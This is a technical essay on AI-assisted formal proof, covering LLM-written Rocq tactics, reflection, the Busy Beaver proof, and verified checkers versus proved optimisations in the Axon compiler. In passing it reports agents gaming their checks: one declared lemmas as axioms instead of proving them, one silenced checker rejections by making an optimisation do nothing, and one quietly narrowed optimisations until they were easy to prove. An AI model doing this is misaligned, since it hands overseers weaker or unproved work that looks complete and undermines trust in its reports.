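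One of these tactics performs induction on whatever number, list or other structure the goal is about, simplifies each case and closes those that have become plain equalities. The model extracted it from a one-line proof about binary numbers. It later helped prove that two infinite trees with the same shape and labels have the same label at the end of any path. CoqHammer, a program that searches for Rocq proofs with the help of external provers, could not prove this theorem directly, but it solved the cases once the tactic had split the theorem into them.

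Most of the tactics were useless:

| Stage | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tactics proposed | 35,408 | 49,909 |
| Valid Rocq code | 13,174 | 16,902 |
| Passed the test for usefulness | 2,025 | 5,766 |

In the last stage, Fang and colleagues tried each tactic at 93,424 places in proofs from a different library. They kept a tactic if it changed the goal without an error in at least 10% of those places, but not in all of them. The test is loose because a tactic that turns a provable goal into an unprovable one can pass it. Such a tactic wastes search time but does no other harm.

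CoqHammer alone proved 1,592 of 6,199 theorems from four other projects, including CompCert. With DeepSeek's tactics it proved 1,972, or 23.87% more. Some of the gain may come from extra time, because the extended prover could spend up to ten minutes on a theorem and call CoqHammer repeatedly, while a single call stops after 20 seconds. However, the same search proved only 1,708 theorems when it also used the tactics that had failed the usefulness test, so filtering the tactics mattered.

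Fang and colleagues also gave the tactics to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and tested it on a sample of 200 theorems. The agent proved 71 on its own, 101 with CoqHammer and 111 with the extended CoqHammer. The extension increased the number of theorems proved by 9.90% and reduced token use by 10.51%. The increase was only ten theorems out of 200, so it could be partly due to chance. The agent gained much more, 30 theorems, from CoqHammer itself, which people wrote.

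A model can also leave the writing of proofs to a fixed program. *SCOPE* (Zhou and Li, 2026) takes this approach because a proof fails if any essential number in it is wrong. If a model gets each number right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a proof with 15 numbers only 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 3.5% of the time. In their system, a small model with 135 million parameters only chooses operations from a list of 194 and what to apply them to. An exact calculator carries out each operation, and another program uses templates to turn the result into a Lean proof.

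Suppose the task is to show that x² + 2x + 5 is never negative. The model might choose to subtract (x + 1)². The calculator finds that x² + 2x + 5 − (x + 1)² = 4, and the model chooses a final step that suits this remainder. The template program then writes a proof based on the identity x² + 2x + 5 = (x + 1)² + 4. Lean checks this proof, so neither the calculator nor the template program has to be proved correct.

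Lean accepted proofs for 191 of 218 test problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a much larger but old model, solved 18, though the comparison was unequal because it had to write entire proofs and do the arithmetic itself. In a more informative test, the small model received the calculator's result one step late, with nothing else changed, and solved 117 problems instead of 191. The template program produced valid proofs for all 218 problems when it received the correct choices, so the remaining failures came from the model's decisions. The method's main limit is its list of operations. Zhou and Li extended the list to 220 operations to cover new kinds of problem from a public collection, and the model's own choices then led to accepted proofs for 45% of the 623 problems that the system could express.

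### Reflection: replacing a proof with a calculation

To prove b + (a + c) = (c + b) + a, an ordinary tactic writes out a chain of small steps, each of which swaps two parts of a sum or moves the brackets:

b + (a + c) = (a + c) + b = (c + a) + b = c + (a + b) = c + (b + a) = (c + b) + a

Reflection replaces this chain with a calculation:

1. Encode the goal as data. Let 1, 2 and 3 stand for a, b and c. The two sides become the trees e₁ = Plus(2, Plus(1, 3)) and e₂ = Plus(Plus(3, 2), 1). A function val(e, s) turns a tree back into a sum, where s gives the value of each numbered variable.
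2. Run the check. The function "check" lists the numbers in each tree, sorts both lists and compares them. Here the lists 2, 1, 3 and 3, 2, 1 both become 1, 2, 3, so the answer is "true".
3. Apply a theorem that someone has proved once:

for all e₁, e₂, s: check(e₁, e₂) = true ⟹ val(e₁, s) = val(e₂, s)

4. Return to the original goal. The kernel evaluates val on both trees and confirms that the results are the two sides of the equation.

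The theorem means that if the check succeeds, the equation the data represents is true. The proof uses induction to show that the value of a tree equals the total of its list. Sorting does not change that total, because any reordering amounts to a series of swaps between neighbours, each of which preserves it. So if the two sorted lists are identical, the original sums are equal.

The program that encodes the goal does not need to be proved correct. If it encoded a as c on one side, the sums in the last step would not match the goal, and the kernel would reject the proof.

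A check that always returned "false" would satisfy the theorem, but this one is also right when it returns "false". In that case, some variable occurs more often on one side than on the other. Setting that variable to 1 and all others to 0 makes the two sides differ, so the equation does not hold in general. The check therefore answers every question of this kind correctly, which makes it a decision procedure. But it can't use outside facts, such as an assumption that a = b.

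Reflection also makes the proof object smaller. Suppose the two sides of an equation are sums of the same 100 variables, with one side in reverse order. A simple tactic that swaps neighbours needs 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 swaps, and the proof object records every one. A tactic based on merge sort needs fewer than 600 comparisons, with a few recorded steps for each. The reflective proof contains the two encoded sums (200 variable numbers in all), the list of variables, and a reference to the theorem. Its size grows in proportion to the number of variables n, while the other two proofs grow roughly like n² and n log n. The kernel still has to sort the lists when it checks the reflective proof, but the proof object doesn't record the sorting steps.

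### Boyer and Moore's metafunctions, and Harrison's doubts

Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, introduced an early practical version of this idea for their prover, NQTHM. Harrison explains how it worked. A user writes a function f that simplifies formulas and proves the following theorem in NQTHM itself:

for all F, A: meaning(f(F), A) = meaning(F, A)

Once NQTHM has proved that simplifying a formula F with f never changes its meaning, whatever values A its variables have, it adds f to its built-in methods. Boyer and Moore used this to cancel terms that appear on both sides of an equation, for example to turn a + (b + c) = b + d into a + c = d. One of them spent a day on the correctness proof.

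NQTHM ran f as compiled Lisp code, which did not quite match the mathematical function in the theorem. Whole numbers in that version of Lisp had a maximum size, and a sum that exceeded it wrapped around to a wrong value without an error. Boyer and Moore therefore used a special addition function that failed when this happened.

Harrison doubted that reflection was worth the trouble. An ordinary tactic can often run within a constant factor of the speed of a direct algorithm. HOL, for instance, has a tactic for reordering sums whose running time grows no faster than that of a direct comparison. Users of provers also spent most of their time thinking, not waiting for the computer. And the fastest algorithms rely on arrays and pointers, which make programs hard to prove correct. By 1995 only one major prover had used reflection, and its users seldom did. Nobody had found a natural problem that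 a decision procedure could solve quickly but for which step-by-step proofs were infeasible.

NQTHM's successor, ACL2, still lets users add proof routines that they have proved correct. The same approach can also build a prover in stages, with each version used to prove the next one correct. Rocq and Lean support reflection without any addition to the system, because their kernels can evaluate functions while checking a proof.

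### What compiled code adds to the trusted base

A kernel evaluates functions more slowly than compiled code does, so Lean offers two ways to run a check. With the tactic "decide", the kernel evaluates the check. With "native_decide", Lean compiles the check to machine code, runs it and accepts the answer as an axiom.

The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and much more. Lean lets programmers replace a function in compiled code with a faster version, written for example in C, sometimes without proving that the two versions agree. Carneiro (2025), in the Lean forum discussion *ofReduceBool and all that*, points out that the axiom therefore covers an unlimited set of compiler extensions. In Carneiro's view, listing a proof's axioms is useful here mainly for confirming that the proof does not use this one.

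Lean users have derived a contradiction this way. Their program called a function twice with the same number, so the two results must be equal in Lean's logic. But the compiled function read a counter that changed between the calls, so native_decide proved that the results were different.

An agent that cannot get a slow check through the kernel may resort to native_decide. Allowing only Lean's three standard axioms prevents this. Where speed matters more, a developer can permit the axiom that native_decide adds, but should then read the code of the check and of any replacements it uses.

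### The fifth Busy Beaver value

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and its next state. Some machines with five states and two symbols halt when started on a tape full of zeros, and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, proved in Rocq that it is 47,176,870. Their proof is the largest example of reflection discussed here.

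Blanchard and colleagues had to prove that every Turing machine in a given set either halts within a fixed number of steps or never halts. No program can decide whether any given Turing machine halts, so they used several programs, called deciders. Each answers "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and each has a proof that its definite answers are correct.

There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state machines. To avoid examining them all, the proof starts with a machine that has no instructions and tries the possible ways to fill in each instruction only when a machine needs it. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, because instructions that a machine never reaches make no difference, and neither do the names of the states. Rocq carries out this search too, so the proof guarantees that no relevant machine is missing.

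| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Loop detection | 175,373,810 |
| n-gram Closed Position Set | 6,005,142 |
| Repeated Word List | 6,577 |
| Simulation for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Finite automata | 23 |
| Weighted finite automata | 17 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

Loop detection looks for machines that repeat the same behaviour forever, either in one place or moving steadily along the tape. It settles almost 97% of the machines, and the first two methods together settle all but 6,837.

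The n-gram, word-list and automaton methods look for a set of situations that includes the starting point, that no step can leave and in which the machine never halts. For example, suppose a machine has one state, in which it writes 1 and moves right if it reads 0, and halts if it reads 1. The situations in which it reads 0 and everything to its right is 0 form such a set. The starting tape is in the set and each step leads to another situation in it, so this one short description is enough to prove that the machine never halts, even though the tape keeps changing.

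The proof contains a table that lists, for each of about 8,000 machines, which decider and settings to use or which certificate to check. The 40 certificates for the automaton methods came from outside Rocq, some after weeks of computer search. A wrong table entry could make the proof fail but could not make it accept a wrong answer.

The last 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, eventually repeats itself, but only after about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps, which is too many to simulate directly. The Rocq proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

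This example partly answers Harrison's doubts. The longest-running machine that halts takes more than 47 million steps, and an ordinary tactic would have to justify each one with rules of logic. That may be only a constant factor slower than running the machine, but the difference matters over so many steps. The proof initially took about 13 hours to check on a laptop. Splitting it among 13 processor cores cut this to 3 hours, and also using Rocq's compiled evaluation cut it to 45 minutes.

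Compiled evaluation enlarges the trusted base in Rocq too, but the proof's list of axioms doesn't show it. The only axiom listed is the standard one that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. Anyone auditing a Rocq proof has to check for compiled evaluation separately.

The proved deciders replaced the human judgment used in earlier work on these problems. In 1983, Brady published the fourth Busy Beaver value after inspecting printouts of the most difficult machines, and reported that it was "determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would stop. The new proof confirms the value using three of the deciders, with no separate proofs for individual machines.

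With six states, the remaining machines are much harder to settle. In 2025 about 1,214 of roughly 33 billion were still unsettled, even after about 2,000 individual proofs. One of them, Antihydra, in effect starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It halts only if the count of odd numbers so far ever exceeds twice the count of even ones, and nobody knew how to rule that out. An optimiser that handled all but 1,214 of 33 billion programs would be excellent, but finding the sixth Busy Beaver value requires settling every machine that might run longer than the current record holder.

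### How much of this have models both written and proved?

None of these projects shows a model writing a decision procedure and proving it correct. People wrote the Busy Beaver deciders and their proofs. Blanchard and colleagues state that the Rocq proof was written without AI code completion, and think it unlikely that any was used to write the earlier versions of the deciders. In later experiments, AI systems proved 58 of the first 100 lemmas of the proof for four states. The models in LLM2Ltac wrote tactics but proved nothing about them, and the model in SCOPE only chose operations.

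One project came closer, in that Spiwack's agent had to prove its small solver for logical formulas correct, but the agent declared some lemmas as axioms instead of proving them. A single small solver is little evidence of how reliably models can write such programs and prove them correct.

The compiler projects provide stronger but indirect evidence. A theorem about a decision procedure has the same form as one about a compiler pass: for every input, any definite result is correct. Agents have proved compiler-pass theorems much harder than the one about reordering sums. They can probably also write simple decision procedures and prove them correct. It is less clear how they would do on a task like the Busy Beaver problem, where much of the work was finding methods that covered the remaining machines.

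An ordinary tactic is the sensible starting point for a model that needs to automate a proof step, because the tactic itself does not have to be proved correct and a mistake in it wastes only time. Reflection becomes worthwhile when the tactic's proofs are too large or too slow to check. The tactic is still useful then, because a developer can compare its results with the reflective check's on small examples before anyone tries to prove the check correct.

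## Proving only the checker and leaving the generator unproved

In a reflective proof, the program that encodes the goal needs no proof, because the kernel would catch its mistakes. A whole generator can likewise stay unproved if it supplies a certificate with each output and a verified checker accepts or rejects that output. This is the main alternative to proving the generator, and Axon uses it for almost all its optimisations.

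### Why a proved checker is enough

Let M be any program that proposes an output y and a certificate c for each input x. M could be a program that a language model wrote, or the model itself. Let V be the checker, and suppose someone has proved that V is sound:

for all x, y, c: V(x, y, c) = accept ⟹ S(x, y)

This must hold whatever the certificate contains. We can now build a new program G from M and V:

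1. Run M on x to get y and c.
2. Run V on x, y and c.
3. If V accepts, deliver y. Otherwise, decline.

G satisfies the formula for a proved generator:

for all x, y: G(x) = OK(y) ⟹ S(x, y)

G delivers y only after V has accepted y for the same x, and V is sound, so S(x, y) holds. This proof does not depend on how M works.

Tristan and Leroy (2008), in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, call this a "trivial theorem", but it gives the generator's developer a lot of freedom. The generator can be written in any programming language and can use heuristics or random choices that usually, but not always, produce correct code. Nobody has to prove that it finishes, although a real system needs a time limit. One checker can also work with several generators.

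The formal guarantee is therefore the same as for a generator with its own proof, but V has to run every time, which adds to the running time. G covers an input only if M finds a good output and V can confirm it. People or models have to prove V correct instead of M, which Leroy considers attractive if V is smaller and simpler than M. V often is, because confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but confirming that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

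If M is an optimiser and V rejects its new code, G can simply return the original.

### From translation validation to proved validators

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the idea of checking each run of a compiler. They argued that proving a compiler correct tends to freeze its design, because even a minor change means redoing the proof. Their compiler translated SIGNAL, a language for systems that continuously react to inputs, into C. After each run, a separate analyser compared the SIGNAL program with the C code and produced either a counterexample or a detailed proof. A second program, simple enough that a person could almost verify it by reading it, then checked the proof.

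Their analyser had to work out why a translation was correct. In *Credible Compilation* (Rinard, 1999), the compiler supplies the proof, since its analysis already contains the reasons for each change. Rinard expected this to make it "practical to use buggy compilers", because a proof checker would expose any wrong result.

A checker can have bugs too, and one of them might hide a matching bug in the compiler. Tristan and Leroy point out that checkers are also hard to test, because correct code that a checker should accept is plentiful, but a thorough collection of wrong code that it should reject is difficult to assemble. They therefore used Rocq to prove the correctness of two checkers for optimisations in CompCert that reorder instructions.

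These checkers use symbolic execution, which runs code with symbols in place of actual values. Take the two instructions that GPT-6 Astra's pass for CompCert can swap:

a := x + 1; b := y + 2

If x₀ and y₀ are the initial values of x and y, the code ends with a = x₀ + 1 and b = y₀ + 2. The swapped version ends with the same expressions, so the two have the same effect. Unlike GPT-6 Astra's proof, this kind of checker compares only the final results, not the state in between. The checker's correctness proof must still show that this comparison is enough.

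Equal results are not enough, because a program might crash before reaching them. For example, "x := 1" and "x := x / 0; x := 1" both end by setting x to 1, but the second divides by zero first. The checker therefore also lists every arithmetic operation and memory access in each version, and rejects the new version if it contains any that the old one lacks.

Tristan and Leroy's checkers would reject a change from 1 + 2 to 3, because they compare expressions by their form, without applying the rules of arithmetic. This doesn't matter for an optimisation that only reorders instructions. No checker can recognise every correct change to a program, but a developer can design one that recognises the changes a particular generator makes. Tristan and Leroy later did this for software pipelining, which overlaps successive repetitions of a loop. According to *A simple, verified validator for software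 pipelining* (2010), their checker is provably sound and seems to accept the correct results of most algorithms for the task.

### What an Axon certificate contains

The following program is adapted from one in Rinard's 1999 report. Suppose that only the final value of g matters:

| Line | Original program | Optimised program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | i := 0 | i := 0 |
| 2 | x := 3 | (removed) |
| 3 | if i < 24 go to 4, otherwise go to 6 | if i < 24 go to 4, otherwise go to 6 |
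| 4 | i := i + x | i := i + 3 |
| 5 | g := 2 × i; go to 3 | g := 2 × i; go to 3 |
| 6 | stop | stop |

An Axon certificate for this change would have three main parts:

- **Invariants of each program.** An invariant is a fact that holds whenever a program reaches a certain line. In the original program, x = 3 from line 3 onwards.
- **Relations between the programs.** The variable g has the same value in both programs at every line, and so does i from line 3 onwards.
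- **Matching steps.** Each step of the optimised program corresponds to a path through the original. The step from line 1 to line 3 corresponds to going from line 1 through line 2 to line 3. Every other step corresponds to the same single step in the original.

The checker tests the invariants by looking at every way to reach a line. The original program reaches line 3 either from line 2, which has just set x to 3, or from line 5, which changes only g. If x was 3 at line 5, it is still 3 at line 3. Each step preserves the invariant, so it holds however many times the loop runs.

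Next, the checker symbolically executes each step of the optimised program and the matching path in the original. At line 4, one program calculates i + 3 and the other i + x. The invariant lets the checker replace x with 3, and i has the same value in both programs, so the sums are equal. At line 3, both programs test the same value of i, so they take the same branch. At line 6, g has the same value in both.

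Rinard lists further conditions among the 31 that the checker tests. For instance, every division in the optimised program must match one in the original. Either the divisors must be the same, or the new divisor must be a nonzero constant and an invariant must show that the original divisor was not zero. Every array access must match an original access to the same position in the same array. Axon also confirms that the certificate is about the program it gave to the optimiser. Without this test, an optimiser could supply a valid certificate for a different program.

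The checker's correctness proof shows that, for any two programs and any certificate, if all the conditions hold, then every behaviour of the new program is a possible behaviour of the old one. This proof includes the induction over steps, so an optimisation only has to supply the facts the induction needs.

Rinard reports that the checker has about 1,000 lines of code and its proof more than 4,500. The nine optimisations together have about 1,350 lines, roughly half of which produce certificates. None of these lines has a correctness proof, and the optimisations belong to a class of functions that Lean can run but cannot reason about. The checker and its proof are much larger than the optimisations, but developers can change the optimisations freely. In Rinard's later comparison, proving three optimisations directly took roughly ten times as much development effort as writing versions that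 produce certificates.

### An unsound optimisation and a new heuristic

One of Axon's optimisations moves assignments of constants out of loops so that they run only once. An early version assumed that a variable assigned a constant anywhere in a loop has that value throughout the loop. This is false for a loop that sets k to 1, uses k, sets k to 2 and uses k again. Moving both assignments before the loop would give k the same value at both uses.

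The optimisation was therefore unsound, but Axon could still use it safely. Most loops give such a variable only one constant. In those loops, the assumption was true, the certificate passed and Axon kept the faster code. In the others, the checker found that the invariant was false, and Axon continued with the code from before the optimisation. A proof of the optimisation itself would have failed until someone added the missing condition.

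The other case concerns register allocation, which decides which values stay in the processor's few registers and which go to slower memory. Rinard asked the coding agent to study the compiled code and suggest improvements. The agent proposed a new heuristic for choosing which values to move to memory, which made programs up to 1.85 times as fast. It wrote the change within minutes, and the whole task took less than an hour, including tests. No proof had to change, and Rinard did not read the code. A poor heuristic could have slowed the compiled programs but could not have made them incorrect.

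### Why the checker rejects results

When the checker rejects a result, the user loses an optimisation. This can happen for three reasons, and Rinard found examples of each by having an agent test Axon on random programs:

1. The change is wrong. Axon's register allocator sometimes put two variables in the same register because the program never read one of them again. But the program still wrote to that variable, which destroyed the value of the other.
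2. The change is correct but the certificate is wrong. One optimisation merges a multiplication and the following addition into a single instruction. If a jump led to the multiplication, the certificate matched the jump with a path that went one instruction too far, to the addition.
3. The change and the certificate are correct but the checker is too strict. For each division, the checker required the number being divided to correspond to a variable in the original program. Only the divisor can cause a division by zero, so this requirement ruled out some correct changes for no reason.

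In the first 4,800 random programs, the agent found 27 combinations of an optimisation and a condition that its certificate failed. It eliminated them with 13 repairs, six to the optimisations or their certificates and seven to the checker. Only the repair to the register allocator corrected a change that Rinard describes as wrong, so most of the faults had made Axon discard correct optimisations.

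Each repair to the checker required changes to its proof. The largest repair, which made the checker skip conditions for parts of a program that can never run, added 31 lines to the checker and 196 to the proof. After these 13 repairs, another 9,156 test programs exposed only one new kind of rejection.

Fewer rejections do not necessarily mean better coverage. In one case, the loop optimisation changed the code correctly but supplied a wrong certificate. The agent responded by making the optimisation leave the code unchanged whenever this situation arose. The rejections stopped, but the compiled programs were no faster than before.

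### What checking costs in running time

The share of optimisation time that Axon spends on checking varies greatly:

| Optimisation | Share spent on checking |
|---|---|
| Lighter optimisations | about 90% or more |
| Removing dead assignments | about 30% |
| Register allocation | under 2% |

A dead assignment is one whose result the program never uses.

The share depends heavily on how long the optimisation takes. Rinard later timed constant propagation, which replaces variables with known constants, and a combined pass that removes unreachable code and dead assignments. On the program that took longest to compile, checking took 401 milliseconds for constant propagation and 396 for the combined pass. The checker has to go through the whole program in either case. Register allocation is the most complex of Axon's optimisations, so its share is probably low mainly because the allocation takes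 a long time.

A generator with its own proof avoids the cost of checking, but it isn't always faster. These are Rinard's times for constant propagation on two benchmark programs, in milliseconds:

| Step | Small program | Slowest program |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising and producing the certificate | 0.2 | 28.7 |
| Checking | 9.1 | 401.2 |
| Total with checking | 9.3 | 429.9 |
| Version with its own proof | 5.4 | 4,127.4 |

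The proved version was faster on 13 of the 24 benchmark programs, most of them small. On the slowest program, it took almost ten times as long as optimising and checking together. To make the proof easier, the agent had chosen simpler but slower methods for the proved version, such as searching through lists instead of using hash tables. But for the combined pass, the proved version was faster on 23 of the 24.

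Developers can reduce checking time by combining several light optimisations and checking only the final result, but one wrong change then causes the checker to reject all of them. They can also make the checker faster. Rinard's agent added a quick route for common cases, which made checks for constant propagation 2.6 to 4.2 times as fast. This took two working sessions because the agent also had to update the checker's proof.

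### When this arrangement fails

Some correct outputs have no short certificate. A checker can confirm that a plan reaches its goal by following the steps, but confirming that the plan is optimal requires evidence about all the alternatives, which can be as large as the search that found the plan. LeanPlan avoids this problem with its one-time proof about the heuristic. A certificate that is merely hard to find, like some of those in the Busy Beaver proof, is less of a problem, because the search for it doesn't have to be proved correct.

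In other cases, a rejection is unacceptable. Axon can discard an optimisation, but it needs the steps that break the source program into simple operations and turn these into machine instructions. If a checker rejected their output, the user would have no compiled program. Rinard therefore had the agent prove these steps themselves correct. Using a checker instead would have made it practically impossible to prove Axon's totality theorem, which guarantees that every well-formed program compiles.

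Checking can also take longer than the work itself, as it does for constant propagation. Nine milliseconds hardly matter if someone compiles a program once and runs it for years, but they might matter in a generator that has to answer thousands of requests a second. For some tasks, the checker has to redo all the work. To confirm the total of a column of numbers, a checker with no other information has to add them up, so proving it correct amounts to proving a generator correct.

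## Counting the cost

A proved generator and an unproved generator with a verified checker offer the same guarantee, so the choice between them depends largely on how much work each takes. Compiler developers have usually judged this from experience. Rinard measured it by having one coding agent build the same three optimisations for the Axon compiler both ways.

### The same optimisations, built twice

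Rinard began with a version of Axon that had the verified checker but no real optimisations. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, then added unreachable code elimination, dead assignment elimination and constant propagation. Constant propagation here also does arithmetic in advance and resolves conditional jumps whose outcome is already known.

The agent wrote a checked version of each, which supplies a certificate with every result. It then wrote a proved version, which has its own correctness proof in Lean and needs no certificate. The agent built dead assignment elimination as an extension of the unreachable code pass, so its figures below cover only the extension:

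| Work | Sessions | Active time (h:min) | New tokens (millions) | New lines of code | New lines of proof | Prompts from Rinard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code, checked | 1 | 0:18 | 0.49 | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code, proved | 8 | 5:58 | 12.27 | 549 | 4,348 | 21 |
| Dead assignments, checked | 4 | 1:05 | 1.86 | 287 | 0 | 7 |
| Dead assignments, proved | 14 | 8:11 | 16.35 | 734 | 8,158 | 37 |
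| Constant propagation, checked | 3 | 1:10 | 1.75 | 149 | 0 | 15 |
| Constant propagation, proved | 15 | 9:40 | 17.86 | 1,079 | 6,131 | 59 |
| Updates to the checker | 6 | 3:55 | 7.04 | 157 | 791 | 24 |

Active time is the time the agent spent working or exchanging messages with Rinard. The proved version took 19.9 times as much active time as the checked one for unreachable code, 7.6 times as much for dead assignments and 8.3 times as much for constant propagation. It used 25.0, 8.8 and 10.2 times as many tokens, respectively.

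Nearly all the extra effort went into proofs. For example, the checker had rejected correct certificates for two unusual kinds of jump, including an instruction that jumps to itself. Fixing this changed about as many lines of code as the whole checked version of unreachable code elimination, but it took more than five times as many tokens because the checker's own proof had to change too.

Rinard treats such updates as work on shared infrastructure, since every optimisation benefits from a better checker. Counting them with the checked versions lowers the ratios to between 3.5 and 4.3. In total, the proved versions took almost 24 hours of active time, compared with about six and a half hours for the checked versions and the updates combined.

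Even the lower ratios leave out the original work on the checker, which Axon already had. Someone starting from scratch would have to write its roughly 1,000 lines of code and 4,500 lines of proof. The three proved versions needed about 16,400 lines of proof after deletions, so building a checker looks worthwhile even for three optimisations.

Proofs also delay when new code is safe to use. While the agent was first building Axon, features usually worked long before their proofs did, and Rinard reports that the compiler was unverified for most of those 34 days. A checked optimisation, by contrast, is safe as soon as the agent connects it to the checker.

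The exact ratios deserve little weight because they come from one attempt at each version, by one agent with one supervisor, on a small language. The ratio of 19.9 depends on a job that took only 18 minutes, and twenty more minutes of debugging on that job would have cut the ratio to 9.4. The measured gap may also be too small, because the agent wrote each checked version first and could reuse its design in the proved one. The experiment does support the conclusion that proving these optimisations took several times as much work as checking them, and that one person and an agent could do either within days.

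### What the agent left out to make the proofs easier

The finished versions of each optimisation do almost the same thing, but the proved ones did less at first. The agent repeatedly narrowed an optimisation until its proof became manageable, and Rinard had to tell it to restore what was missing.

The first proved version of unreachable code elimination replaced each unreachable instruction with one that halts the program, instead of deleting it. If an unreachable instruction 4 is deleted, instruction 7 becomes instruction 6, so every jump to 7 needs a new target, and the proof has to relate all the old positions to the new ones. Replacing instruction 4 with a halt leaves the other instructions in place, so the new program is correct but no shorter than the old one.

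Instead of proving that its search for reachable instructions was correct, the agent also had the compiler test each search's result and skip the optimisation if the test failed. This amounts to a small checker inside the proved version. At Rinard's direction, the agent later deleted the unreachable instructions properly and proved the search correct.

For dead assignments, the agent at first covered only three of the nine kinds of assignment in the language. It also treated an assignment as dead only if the program never read the variable anywhere. Take these three instructions, and suppose that nothing after them reads x:

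x := 1; y := x; x := 2

The last assignment is dead, but the early version kept it because the program reads x in the middle. The agent needed two attempts to lift this restriction, and the first covered only temporary variables that the compiler had created.

The remaining difference was that the proved version removes less dead code in a single run. If the program assigns a value to a, copies a to b and never reads b, the copy is dead, and without it so is the assignment to a. The checked version removes both, while the proved version removes only the copy. The agent's stated reason was that this was easier to prove. Rinard got the same effect as the checked version by having the compiler repeat the proved pass until it finds nothing more to remove, which takes at least one extra run.

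All these narrower versions were sound. Rinard noticed the gaps because he knew what each optimisation was supposed to do. A less attentive supervisor would have ended up with weaker optimisations that were easier to prove correct. This need for close supervision is easy to overlook when estimating how much work a proof takes.

The agent made similar compromises on speed. To find constants, the compiler works out which variables have known values at each instruction. A value can travel around a loop, so the compiler keeps updating these facts until nothing changes, a state called a fixed point. The simple method goes through the whole program in every round of updates. A worklist method keeps a list of the instructions that a recent change might affect and revisits only those. If a change affects five instructions in a program of 10,000, the worklist method visits those five instead of all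 10,000.

The agent chose the simple method because it is easier to reason about. The resulting version of constant propagation had a complete proof but was unusable because it became unresponsive on the larger benchmark programs. When Rinard asked for improvements, the agent identified the bottleneck and switched to worklists, which made the dead-assignment analysis 137 times as fast on average. The proofs still required the analysis to reach a fixed point. The agent had not proved that the new method would reach one, so it added a final sweep through the program to check. A proof completed in another session made the sweep unnecessary for constant propagation, which ran about seven times as fast without it. The proved versions still contain several other choices that slow them down.

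The checked versions were easier to speed up. In a single session, the agent made certificate production for the combined pass 6.7 times as fast on average, partly by replacing a list with a hash set, and it didn't have to change any proofs.

### When the proof pays for itself

A proved generator costs more to build but may cost less to run. Five quantities determine when it has paid for itself:

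- D, the extra cost of developing the proved version
- m, the number of later changes to the generator
- R, the extra cost of repairing the proof after each change
- c, the cost of one use of the checked version, including the check
- v, the cost of one use of the proved version

The number of uses needed to break even is

N = (D + m × R) / (c − v)

The number of uses needed to break even is the total extra cost of the proof divided by what it saves on each use. The formula applies only if c is greater than v. Otherwise, a proved run costs at least as much as a checked one, and no number of uses will recover the extra cost.

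Take constant propagation, and assume at first that nobody changes it afterwards. The extra active time is 9 hours 40 minutes minus 1 hour 10 minutes, or 30,600 seconds. On one of the small benchmark programs, a checked run takes 9.28 milliseconds and a proved run 5.36:

N = 30,600 / (0.00928 − 0.00536) ≈ 7.8 million compilations

If each later change needs one more session of average length, about 39 minutes, every change adds almost 600,000 compilations to this total. On the slowest program, a checked run takes 430 milliseconds and a proved run takes 4,127 milliseconds, so the proved version never breaks even there. Large programs account for most of the running time in a realistic mixture. When all 24 benchmark programs are compiled once, constant propagation takes 7.2 seconds with the proved version and 1.4 seconds with the checked version.

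The combined pass for unreachable code and dead assignments does better. Its proved version took 45,960 seconds longer to develop, counting the work on both parts, but takes 1.14 seconds on the 24 programs, compared with 1.66 for the checked version. It makes up the extra development time after about 87,000 rounds through the whole set, or 2.1 million compilations.

These calculations value a second of the agent's time the same as a second of compiling, but their prices are very different. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, lists prices of $20 per million tokens written and $0.20 per million reread from earlier in the conversation, for a newer model than the one Rinard used. At those prices, the model's work on constant propagation would cost roughly $492 for the proved version, $448 more than the $44 for the checked one.

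If a processor costs five cents an hour, the 3.92 milliseconds saved on the small program are worth about $0.00000005, and breaking even takes some 8 billion compilations instead of 7.8 million. Paying someone $100 an hour to watch the agent for all eight and a half hours would add $850 to D and almost triple the number of compilations needed. Saving the cost of checks is therefore a poor reason to prove a compiler optimisation. Better reasons are that the task has no short certificate, that the generator has to answer very quickly, or that users cannot accept a rejected result.

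The formula gives a different result when a language model produces every output itself. If each call reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500, it costs 1.4 cents at the same list prices (input costs $4 per million tokens). A generator that replaces these calls recovers the $492 spent on a proved version after about 35,000 outputs, or the $44 spent on a checked version after about 3,200, provided that a verified checker already exists. Both figures leave out the supervisor's time and the solver that would have to check the model's answers. For a task that recurs this often, replacing the model with an ordinary program soon pays off, but proving that program as well usually doesn't pay off when a checker is available.

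### The falling price of proof

Before coding agents, only large projects by experts produced proofs on this scale. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of such work, reports that the original CompCert had about 35,000 lines, of which 13% were the compiler and 87% specifications and proofs. Rinard estimates that CompCert and similar compilers took several person-years of effort. The first correctness proofs for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

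The effort made CompCert unusually reliable. Ringer and colleagues recount that a tool for generating random C programs found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the proved parts of CompCert.

Agents have not made proofs shorter. CompCert had almost seven lines of specification and proof for every line of compiler, and Rinard's agent wrote about eight lines of theorems and proofs for every line of its proved optimisations. But the price of each line has changed. The agent used between 2,000 and 2,900 tokens per new line of proof in all three cases, or about seven cents at Opus 5.5's list prices.

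Such a stable figure would make costs easier to predict, and experience with seL4 also suggests that they are predictable. Ringer and colleagues cite one study of that project which found that effort was proportional to proof length, and another which found that proof length grew with the square of the length of the property being proved. If both patterns hold for agents, doubling the length of the property would quadruple the length and cost of its proof. Nobody has tested this for agents, and three optimisations by a single agent are not enough to establish it.

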